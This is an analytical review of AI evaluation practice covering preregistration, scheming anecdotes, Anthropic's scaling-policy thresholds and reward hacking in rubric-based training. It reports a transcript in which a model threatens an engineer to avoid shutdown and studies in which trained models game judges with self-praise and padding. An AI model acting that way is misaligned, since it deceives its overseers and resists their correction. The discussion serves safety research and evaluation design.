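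As in the biology trial, the summary is worded more confidently than the registered analysis. In their abstract, Blandfort and Pawar report a robust effect in which models describe themselves more favourably than they describe AI agents in general. They explain later that they added this comparison after seeing the test results. The finding may well be right, since a related prediction they had registered held, but someone who reads only the abstract would think the comparison was planned.

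### Anecdotes about scheming

Research on AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, has had fewer preregistered tests and has relied more on striking stories. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that researchers in both fields were too quick to see human traits in their subjects, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory. They also criticise weak or missing controls.

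In a famous anecdote from the ape research, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or named the water and then the bird. Nobody could tell which without a record of all the other pairs of signs she made. A transcript in which a model threatens an engineer to avoid being shut down raises similar questions. Readers need to know how many transcripts the researchers looked through, and how often the model makes threats in the same story when nobody plans to shut it down.

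Defenders of this research can reply that one genuine transcript is enough to show that a model can behave this way. If millions of people use a model, something it does once in 10,000 conversations will happen often, and a company may want to guard against it before anyone has measured the rate. Researchers also can't register a test for behaviour that nobody has thought of yet. These are good reasons to publish anecdotes, but they don't support claims about how common the behaviour is or why the model does it, and Summerfield and colleagues' criticism is strongest against those claims. Researchers can follow up a striking transcript with a registered test, including a control condition, on the next model.

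In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models' predictions of their own behaviour apparently reflected some knowledge of how AI systems behave, but little about themselves in particular. When models were given the exact questions from a test, these predictions correlated with what they did at 0.24. The same models' predictions about capable AI agents in general correlated with that behaviour at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves at 0.35. Without these controls, the 0.24 correlation would have looked like modest self-knowledge.

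### What a report should disclose

The STREAM standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, scores a company's report on 28 criteria, giving a full point, half a point or nothing for each. The report should state what evidence would disprove its conclusions and whether the company registered this in advance. It should also predict how well models will do in the near future, and state how long staff had to interpret the results before release and any notable disagreements among them. All of this must be in a single document, so that readers don't have to piece it together.

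The standard applies only to how tests are reported. A company can get full marks for a poor test if it describes the test fully, and it isn't penalized for choosing the pass mark after seeing the scores if it discloses that. This gives companies little incentive to commit early, but it makes late choices visible, and McCaslin and colleagues deliberately kept the burden on safety teams low. They offer only preliminary guidance for trials with human participants, such as Active Site's.

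Several criteria concern elicitation, or how testers draw out a model's abilities. A company should report which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active and which elicitation techniques it used. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability, the testers did a poor job of drawing it out, or a safeguard blocked the answers.

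### Fixed protocols and elicitation

Good elicitation is hard to reconcile with a fixed plan. Testers improve their prompts and tools by looking at what went wrong, and they can't do this if the plan fixes every prompt in advance. The score then shows what the model can do with those prompts, but a safety team needs to know what the model could do for someone who keeps trying.

Hong and colleagues' participants had four hours of training in how to use AI. Of those with access to it, 40% never uploaded an image, although photographs of an experiment might have helped a model find what went wrong. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so more use alone might not have improved results. Still, Righetti thinks such trials could underestimate what models can do in the real world, partly because other developers may take months to build useful tools around a new model.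 Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

Testers who can keep trying, however, may raise false alarms. Suppose a model can solve 15% of a large set of tasks whatever the prompt, and a score of 20% would raise concern. On a test of 50 tasks, the model has about a 21% chance of reaching 20% by luck. If the testers try ten prompts and report the best score, and chance affects each score independently, the probability of a false alarm rises to about 90%.

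One way to avoid this is to develop the prompts on practice tasks, freeze them, and then run them once on new tasks. Blandfort and Pawar did something similar, but they tuned their methods on six smaller models and then used the same settings for the most advanced ones. For the smaller models, they calculated how much better the models' self-descriptions would have predicted behaviour with the best setting chosen in hindsight. The average correlation would have risen by 0.07, and by as much as 0.28 in a single case. They conclude that their fixed settings can't be hiding a large advantage for the advanced models, but results from smaller models are weak evidence about the advanced ones, which were the most likely to need different settings.

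A team can also register how hard it will try to raise the model's score. A limit of five days on prompt development is easy to check, but the result will understate the danger if practice scores are still climbing on the fifth day. A better rule would be to continue until, say, two days in a row add less than one percentage point. That would keep the team from stopping at the first reassuring score, while leaving it free to follow up what it learns. If the release date arrives while scores are still rising, the result is only a minimum for what the model can do, and the team can't use it to rule out a dangerous ability.

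## Capability thresholds that are meant to trigger safeguards

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability must decide how to respond. Since 2023, AI companies have tried to make this decision before the ability appears, using if-then commitments: if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. Anthropic (2026), looking back on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, gives the example of a model that knows enough biology to help someone create a dangerous weapon. The policy required such a model to have stricter protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

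An if-then commitment consists of a threshold described in words, a test score that stands for it, and a consequence. The threshold might be that a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. No test measures that directly, so evaluators pick a score to represent it, perhaps 60% on questions about laboratory troubleshooting.

A company that doesn't want to apply the safeguard a threshold triggers can reword the threshold to cover fewer models. It can keep the wording but treat a score of 60% as weaker evidence than before, because the test questions are too easy. Or it can accept that the model has crossed the threshold and weaken the safeguard. There may be a good reason for any of these changes. Since 2023, Anthropic has revised the thresholds, evaluations and safeguards in its policy and has published a log of the changes.

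### The first policy and its first revision

In September 2023, Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind.

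Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace an exception to the commitment through the policy's early versions. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened it to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

After a year, Anthropic checked how well it had followed the policy and listed four shortfalls in a log of its updates (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several answers. Staff had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with others they thought better. In one field, the tests weren't designed to show the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale between the current model and the threshold. Anthropic relaxed two of the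 rules it had missed, lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the sixfold margin. It said that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence.

According to the log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the larger change in October 2024 was that the company stopped relying on prespecified evaluations and began to require an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Its reasons were that fixed tests can miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

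The change left outsiders without a fixed score they could have held the company to. But it also meant that staff needed a positive reason to believe a model was safe. With a fixed test, a company can treat a model as safe until it reaches the score, even if the test is poor.

### Acting without proof in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards without having shown that a model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower studies helped little because stronger models came out before the studies ended, as happened with Hong and colleagues' trial with novices. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and writes that preset capability levels proved "far more ambiguous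 than we anticipated".

In this case the commitment did much of what its supporters wanted. Although the evidence was uncertain, Anthropic adopted new protections, including classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, believes that without the commitment Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that get round safeguards. The work depended on many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate.

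That same month, however, Anthropic narrowed one of the safeguards. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control from the threats it covered. From 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders, and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that people seeking a weapon were more likely to use a jailbreak than to steal the model, so the few employees who could steal it added little risk.

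That may be true, but Karnofsky has since written that protecting the weights from the company's own skilled technical staff would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic would therefore probably have struggled to meet the earlier wording, which is a reason to examine the new argument more carefully.

### Karnofsky's case against heavy consequences

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections but moved more demanding measures, such as security against theft by the most capable states, into the recommendations. It dropped the language implying that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals, and a Risk Report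 every three to six months.

Karnofsky begins his argument for the change with the ambiguous evidence. He had expected evaluations to show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous. He now expects a long period in which companies can't show that the risk is low and nobody can make a compelling case that it is high.

Karnofsky also argues that Anthropic could not have built the next set of safeguards in time. Most people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at the next thresholds, which the company's leaders thought models might well reach within two years. He saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

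He doubts that such a pause would have done much good. He thinks some rivals would have treated it as an opportunity, and most people would have taken it for a false alarm because the evidence was still ambiguous.

If all this is right, announcing that a model had crossed a threshold would have badly damaged Anthropic and done little for the public. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments, but he says he felt the pressure himself.

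A simple calculation shows how a heavy consequence can distort measurement. Suppose evaluators think there is a probability p that a model has crossed a threshold. Declaring a crossing costs the company C whether or not it is real, and missing a real one costs L. A company that weighs only these costs will declare a crossing when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If L is 100 and the consequence is a set of classifiers that costs 10, the company will act once p exceeds 10%. If the consequence is a long pause that costs 80, it will wait until p exceeds 80%. The threshold and the tests are the same in both cases, but the company demands much stronger evidence in the second. This difference can decide the outcome in the zone of ambiguity. It wouldn't matter if tests gave clear answers, because p would then be close to 0% or 100%.

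Someone who can't easily change a registered threshold can still bias the result by asking for one more test or by favouring the more reassuring of two interpretations. A more severe consequence increases the temptation. Karnofsky proposes making the consequence less severe so that staff can describe the risk honestly. A company could instead keep the severe consequence and let outsiders with no stake in the release estimate p. That would remove much of the pressure to bias the estimate, though the company would still control much of the evidence the outsiders saw.

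Karnofsky's other premises are also open to dispute. Nobody has tested how rivals and governments would have reacted to a pause under the old policy. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have prompted others to act. Karnofsky's best example of a goal that worked, resistance to jailbreaks, comes from a period when the policy still implied a pause. He attributes that success to the goal being achievable, and thinks public embarrassment and annoyed managers are enough incentive. One company's history can't show how hard its staff would have worked without the threat of a pause.

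### A commitment its author can revise

The most serious objection to Anthropic's policy is that it doesn't bind the company, which can revise it at will. If a model crosses a threshold and the company's leaders don't want to pause, they can change the policy, so the decision depends on what they want at that moment. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a change before the day it takes effect.

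Many people nevertheless relied on the pause commitment. thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Anthropic employee Evan Hubinger responded to an online complaint that the conditions for a pause were unclear by saying they were very clear and pointing to the clause. He has since said that he was describing what the conditions were and never promised that they wouldn't change.

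Habryka argues that Anthropic's staff benefited from this impression because it made working there more socially acceptable and quieted their critics. If the company could drop the commitment when it became burdensome, it gained that goodwill without being bound by it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but notes that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. He says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom.

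Habryka, one of the critics, calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held accountable for breaking a promise. Another critic, thezvi, credits the company for announcing the change before a model's capabilities forced a decision.

A policy can be useful as a dated record, much like a preregistration, even if the company doesn't keep to it. Critics could show exactly what the company had dropped because it had published the earlier wording. But the record doesn't help someone who took a job there because of the pause clause.

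Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first but later viewed it more favourably. They think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the exception had made the commitment conditional from the start. They would rather a company admit its limits than maintain a promise it won't follow, and they value Risk Reports because these also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

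Their remaining complaint is that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. One early goal in the Roadmap was to launch ambitious security projects, which the company did within weeks. In February 2026 Anthropic set a harder goal: by 1 January 2027, its internal methods for finding jailbreaks would match or exceed the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this in October, and preserves the original wording and target date. The test of success was a report comparing the company's own findings with the outsiders', so the record shows that the goal was set in advance, but Anthropic still judged whether it had been met.

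### Other companies and the law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in total that have followed Anthropic. But the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow development without regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

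Some commitments in Anthropic's current policy depend on its competitors. The policy calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions or delay until it can. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. It would be even harder for an outsider to show that Anthropic had broken one of these commitments.

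California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act make part of this practice compulsory by requiring developers of the most advanced models to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. According to Williams and Freund, SB 53 also calls for quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the European code calls for safety and security reports on similar matters. SB 53 gives catastrophic risk a specific legal definition, whereas Anthropic uses the term in its ordinary sense and meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework.

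A duty to publish a framework requires a company to have one and lets outsiders compare it with the company's conduct. It does less to make the framework precise, because each developer still writes its own thresholds.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has had the most trouble defining its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and development. The danger is that models could help build better models so fast that safety work falls behind.

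| Version | Threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI that dramatically speeds up progress |
| February 2026 | One level: AI that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | As before, but explicitly about doubling progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
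| July 2026 | As before, but not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, however much AI contributes |

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the entry-level threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the threshold, along with the duty to make an affirmative case about the risks of any model that crossed it. Anthropic had voluntarily done some of this work in a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but the new version no longer required it.

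The remaining threshold requires AI progress to be twice as fast as both the rate expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI helped much. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally make models the equivalent of 9 times larger each year. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, the equivalent of models becoming 9 × 9 = 81 times larger.

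Suppose other sources of progress have slowed, so that the yearly gain would be only threefold without AI, and AI brings it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, since 3 × 3 = 9. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress is no faster than before. It explained in July that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration, and that in a case like this progress might continue at the same pace. That is a reasonable account of the danger, but the change took effect on 8 July, a week before the assessment date of Anthropic's next Risk Report, when staff had presumably seen much of the relevant data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does list the new wording among the changes to the policy.

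In that report Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic had been less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2 and more likely too high than too low, but it thought the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. With the ninefold baseline, that gives a yearly gain of about 76 times, short of the 81 times needed to cross the threshold. No current measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 76 from 81 with confidence.

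In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but think it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the private report, disagrees, concluding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra bases this on METR's public findings and the July policy, which was still the latest version in early November.

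A second METR report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Readers can't easily convert this estimate into the policy's measure, which uses a baseline from before AI contributed much to research and covers capabilities as a whole. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

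Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. On 10 November the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

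Karnofsky's argument predicts something like this, because once crossing the threshold no longer implied a pause, the company could admit to crossing it on evidence that was still uncertain. But METR had just questioned the company's public estimate in print, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks to investors. Either could have led to the same announcement under the old policy.

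The policy lets Anthropic count both expected and observed acceleration. Zinner points out that counting expected acceleration avoids waiting for benchmark results, which appear only after the research that produced them. It also makes the decision harder to check, because METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. A company that can use a private forecast to declare a threshold met could also use one to explain why it hasn't been met.

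It is also unclear what the declaration requires. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development and systematic checks on its models' behaviour. Anthropic must also get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted. But the November decision was based on models that didn't exist yet, so it doesn't settle whether any current model counts as highly capable. The company told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

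On 30 November Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still opposes stopping development itself, which he calls infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He does want the industry to slow down, and he proposes laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

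Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading company would pause or significantly slow development on its own because of a policy like this. thezvi promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. The November pause is too recent to count as extended, and it doesn't contradict Karnofsky, since Anthropic's plan for the AI research threshold includes no pause. It does show that a company can hold back a product without having committed to it, but without a commitment, it is hard for outsiders to predict whether the company will do so again.

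## Writing the reward before seeing what the model does

Anthropic could reword its threshold for AI research without changing any of its models, because the threshold only described what the models could do. But when developers use a criterion as a training reward, the model adapts to it and can learn to exploit any gap between the score and what the developers wanted. Participants in a psychology experiment can't adapt to the registered analysis in this way, because they don't know what it is.

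### How a reward becomes a target

Researchers call the model they are training the policy, written π. For each prompt x, the policy produces an answer y, and a judge gives that answer a reward R(x, y). Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward:

maximize E[R(x, y)], where π produces the answers y

The designer wants to maximize the true value of the answer, U(x, y), rather than the reward R itself. In mathematics, R can come close to U because a program can check the final answer. Nobody has such a program for medical advice, so developers often use a rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of its items that the judge marks as satisfied.

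Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, work out how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training. They assume that U is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, that the rubric contains some of these with the right weights, and that the judge applies them correctly. Let g_U be the direction in which a training step should move the model, and g_R the direction in which the rubric moves it. Then

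‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ S × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where S measures how sensitive the model's answers are to small changes in its parameters. Adding missing criteria lowers this limit on the error, which is their argument for revising rubrics.

Their proof also suggests why a rubric can work well for a while and then fail. A missing criterion does no harm as long as every answer does equally well on it. For example, a rubric doesn't need a rule against self-praise if no answer ever praises itself. But Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models in training began to add sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often persuaded the judge.

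This is an example of reward hacking, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. The problem predates rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues trained models against a learned reward. Beyond a certain point, further training lowered the models' scores from a more trusted reward model.

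### A model that learned to satisfy its judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical rubric items. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. The panel's scores did not affect training.

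With the weaker judge, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's scores levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the rubric items newly credited by the judge the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65%. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. With the stronger judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the newly credited medical items, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended.

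The judges' most common mistake was giving credit when an item required two things and the answer contained only one. They also credited claims the answer never stated and accepted related ideas as equivalent. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. Strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while strong judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so even a judge that applied them perfectly would reward padding. Mahmoud and colleagues have only correlational evidence for this explanation, and judges without a rubric can be wrong too.

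### Repairing a rubric after reading the answers

Suppose a designer is training a model to answer patients' questions. For one set of symptoms, the rubric gives one point each for the correct diagnosis, the test that would confirm it, the usual treatment, a warning sign that calls for urgent care, and an alternative diagnosis. A focused answer includes everything except the alternative and scores 4. Another answer lists fifteen conditions, with tests, treatments and warning signs for each, and scores 5 because its list includes all five items.

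Training methods like those Mahmoud and Rezaei's teams used compare several answers to the same prompt. They subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is the long list, with a reward of 5, and the other seven are focused, with a reward of 4 each, the average is 4.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The list's normalized reward is then about +2.6, so training makes answers like it more likely. Each focused answer's normalized reward is about −0.4.

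After reading the rollouts, the designer adds a two-point penalty for over-listing. The list now scores 3, and the signs reverse.

This looks like post-hoc rationalization. The designer read the answers, disliked the winner and wrote a rule that made it lose. The size of the penalty is also arbitrary, since any penalty above one point would give the same result in this group.

But the designer had a good reason that did not depend on which answer won. They could have explained before training that a doctor who names fifteen conditions has not made a diagnosis, and left it out of the rubric only because they didn't expect such an answer. The penalty is also meant to improve the model's future answers, not to support a claim about the old ones. It would be hard to defend if the designer were comparing two finished models and wanted the loser to win. In training, the designer can test whether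 the penalty improves the answers. It might instead teach the model to name one condition confidently when three are possible, so the designer should also check questions for which a good doctor would give a list.

The designer could have found another flaw in this rubric without reading any answers. An answer with the wrong diagnosis can earn the other four points and tie with the focused, correct one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how adding up points lets easy items make up for a missed critical one, and discusses scoring rules that give credit only if a whole group of items is satisfied.

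In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) measure the weakness by the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one essential item. Here that share is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. They also found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more weight to less essential items. Five experts simulated by a language model judged which items were essential, so the finding is a reason to recheck those 10 rubrics but doesn't prove that they are wrong.

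### Criteria drift

The designer saw the need for a penalty only after reading answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for this problem. The problem is circular because people need criteria to grade answers but discover some of those criteria only by grading.

In one study, nine practitioners built automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. As they graded outputs, five of the nine wanted to add criteria for failures they had not foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Another participant, deciding whether the model should be allowed to extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

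Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine evaluation criteria before people have judged some outputs. Their participants had at most 40 minutes, and most worked on a task they had not chosen, so their criteria might have settled with more time. The researchers doubt this, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. They compare this to the law, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier ones did not settle.

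Some changes were more defensible than others. Deciding about "#Nike" filled a gap in the original criterion. But two participants first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, then wanted to require only that most were after seeing that the outputs varied. They had lowered the standard to suit the model, and a reward revised this way would do less to improve it. Sticking to an early criterion also had a drawback. One of the two said they had twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with their earlier grades.

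Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, ask whether criteria drift reflects insight or overfitting. They had five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten members of the public write criteria after reading only a prompt, then revise them after reading three models' answers. Five language models did the same.

The experts put most of their professional knowledge into the first round. Dietitians, for example, set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of fibre. None of them had a criterion about how easy the answer was to understand until they saw the outputs, when they wrote an average of 4.2. Their criteria about asking the patient follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The criteria written by experts, the public and the language models also became more similar after the outputs were shown, as all three groups began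 to write about features they could see in the answers.

Some of the late criteria were clearly useful. For example, one dietitian ruled out two diets after an answer had recommended them. The late criteria written by language models mostly described what the answers already contained, which could turn a mistake in an answer into a requirement. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and, if the budget allows, check the outputs slowly for errors and omissions later. They did not test whether early or late criteria lead to better judgments of new answers, so we can't tell from the study whether the drift was insight or overfitting.

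### Rubrics that change during training

If a rubric's gaps appear only as the model changes, developers can try to fill them during training. Rezaei and colleagues do this with OnlineRubrics. Before each update, a language model compares eight pairs of answers to the same prompt, with each pair containing one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new weighted items, which are added to the original human-written ones.

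In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, so an answer that adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid still gets full marks. One rubric item that OnlineRubrics produced in training requires answers to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", the same fault as in the patient's list.

Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. Judges tend to favor long answers, so AlpacaEval also reports a length-corrected rate.

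| Reward used in training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the model before the latest update | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The fixed rubrics raised the win rate by more than 16 points, but the gain disappeared after correcting for length. After the same correction, OnlineRubrics kept a gain of two or three points, and one of its versions did only a tenth of a point better than a fixed rubric with some general requirements added. Both versions beat that rubric more clearly on tests of science questions and difficult instructions.

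In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed less of the rubric. They trained a small model to write video scripts. When all eight scripts for a prompt earn full marks on an item, the item adds the same amount to every score and can't affect training. A language model then replaces it with an item on which the scripts differ. In one case, all eight scripts contained every element the user had requested, so the language model replaced the item checking for those elements with one on whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script got no marks on the new item because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure but didn't explain the supernatural events.

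Models trained with a fixed rubric for each prompt averaged 71.98 out of 100 on twelve fixed measures. The best version of RARE, whose new items targeted flaws in the scripts, averaged 75.80. Changing the rubric did not always help, since two other methods that revise rubrics during training scored 71.61 and 70.37, each below the score for its matching fixed rubric.

GPT-5.4 wrote RARE's new items and also scored the test, so it may have favoured scripts that met its own standards. Two further comparisons make this bias less likely to explain the whole gain. Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred RARE's scripts to those from the fixed rubrics. Five computer science students then compared 60 pairs without knowing which script was RARE's. A majority preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the other script in 13.

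### Testing new items before training

Developers can also learn from answers before training begins. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) test each proposed rubric item on two pairs of answers. For the first pair, they take an answer that satisfies the item and edit it as little as possible so that it doesn't. For the second, they take the best answer a language model can write while violating the item and edit it as little as possible so that it satisfies the item. They keep the item only if the answer that satisfies it is better in both pairs.

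The second pair catches unnecessary items. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a proposed item requires answers to check the options in two separate steps. An answer that explains in one step that only 29 is not divisible by 3 is just as good, so the item fails. Removing the steps from a two-step answer would not show this, because it would leave the answer with no explanation and make the item look valuable. For the over-listing penalty, the designer would start from the best answer that gives a long list and shorten the list. If the patient's symptoms fit many conditions, the shorter answer may be worse, in which case the designer would drop the penalty for that question.

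Yang and colleagues also added a plausible but harmful item to good rubrics and asked language models which version was better. One model chose correctly 72%, 40% and 38% of the time on three benchmarks when it compared only the wording, and 84%, 91% and 73% of the time when it compared answers written to fit each rubric. This is good evidence for looking at answers before settling on a rubric, though it doesn't show that the answers must come from the model being trained.

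*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares attempts at spreadsheet tasks, revises the rubric and then freezes it. In the paper's invented example, one attempt calculates a column of totals with formulas and another pastes in the numbers. A rubric written from the task alone gives both full marks, although only the formulas update if someone changes the data.

On a spreadsheet benchmark, rubrics written using models' attempts at the task passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics written from only the task and the original spreadsheet. Reading attempts probably explains little of this difference, because the language model that wrote the first set had also seen how the correct spreadsheet differed from the original, and repairing rubrics based on a single attempt did not change the grading. Repairs based on attempts by three different models were more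 promising. AI reviewers judged 11 of 19 such repairs to be improvements and 4 to be harmful. In some of the harmful cases, the new rubric accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

### The case for a fixed rubric

A shared mistake is more dangerous during training, because the model's own answers can then shape the standard it has to meet. Rezaei and colleagues instruct the language model that writes their rubric items to base every new item on one of two answers. If both answers have the same fault, there is no difference to turn into an item. If a trick appears only in the newer answer, the language model might mistake it for a strength and make it an item, and training would then reward the trick directly. The language model is also instructed to look for items that separate helpful answers from attempts to game the rubric, but it has to recognise those attempts first.

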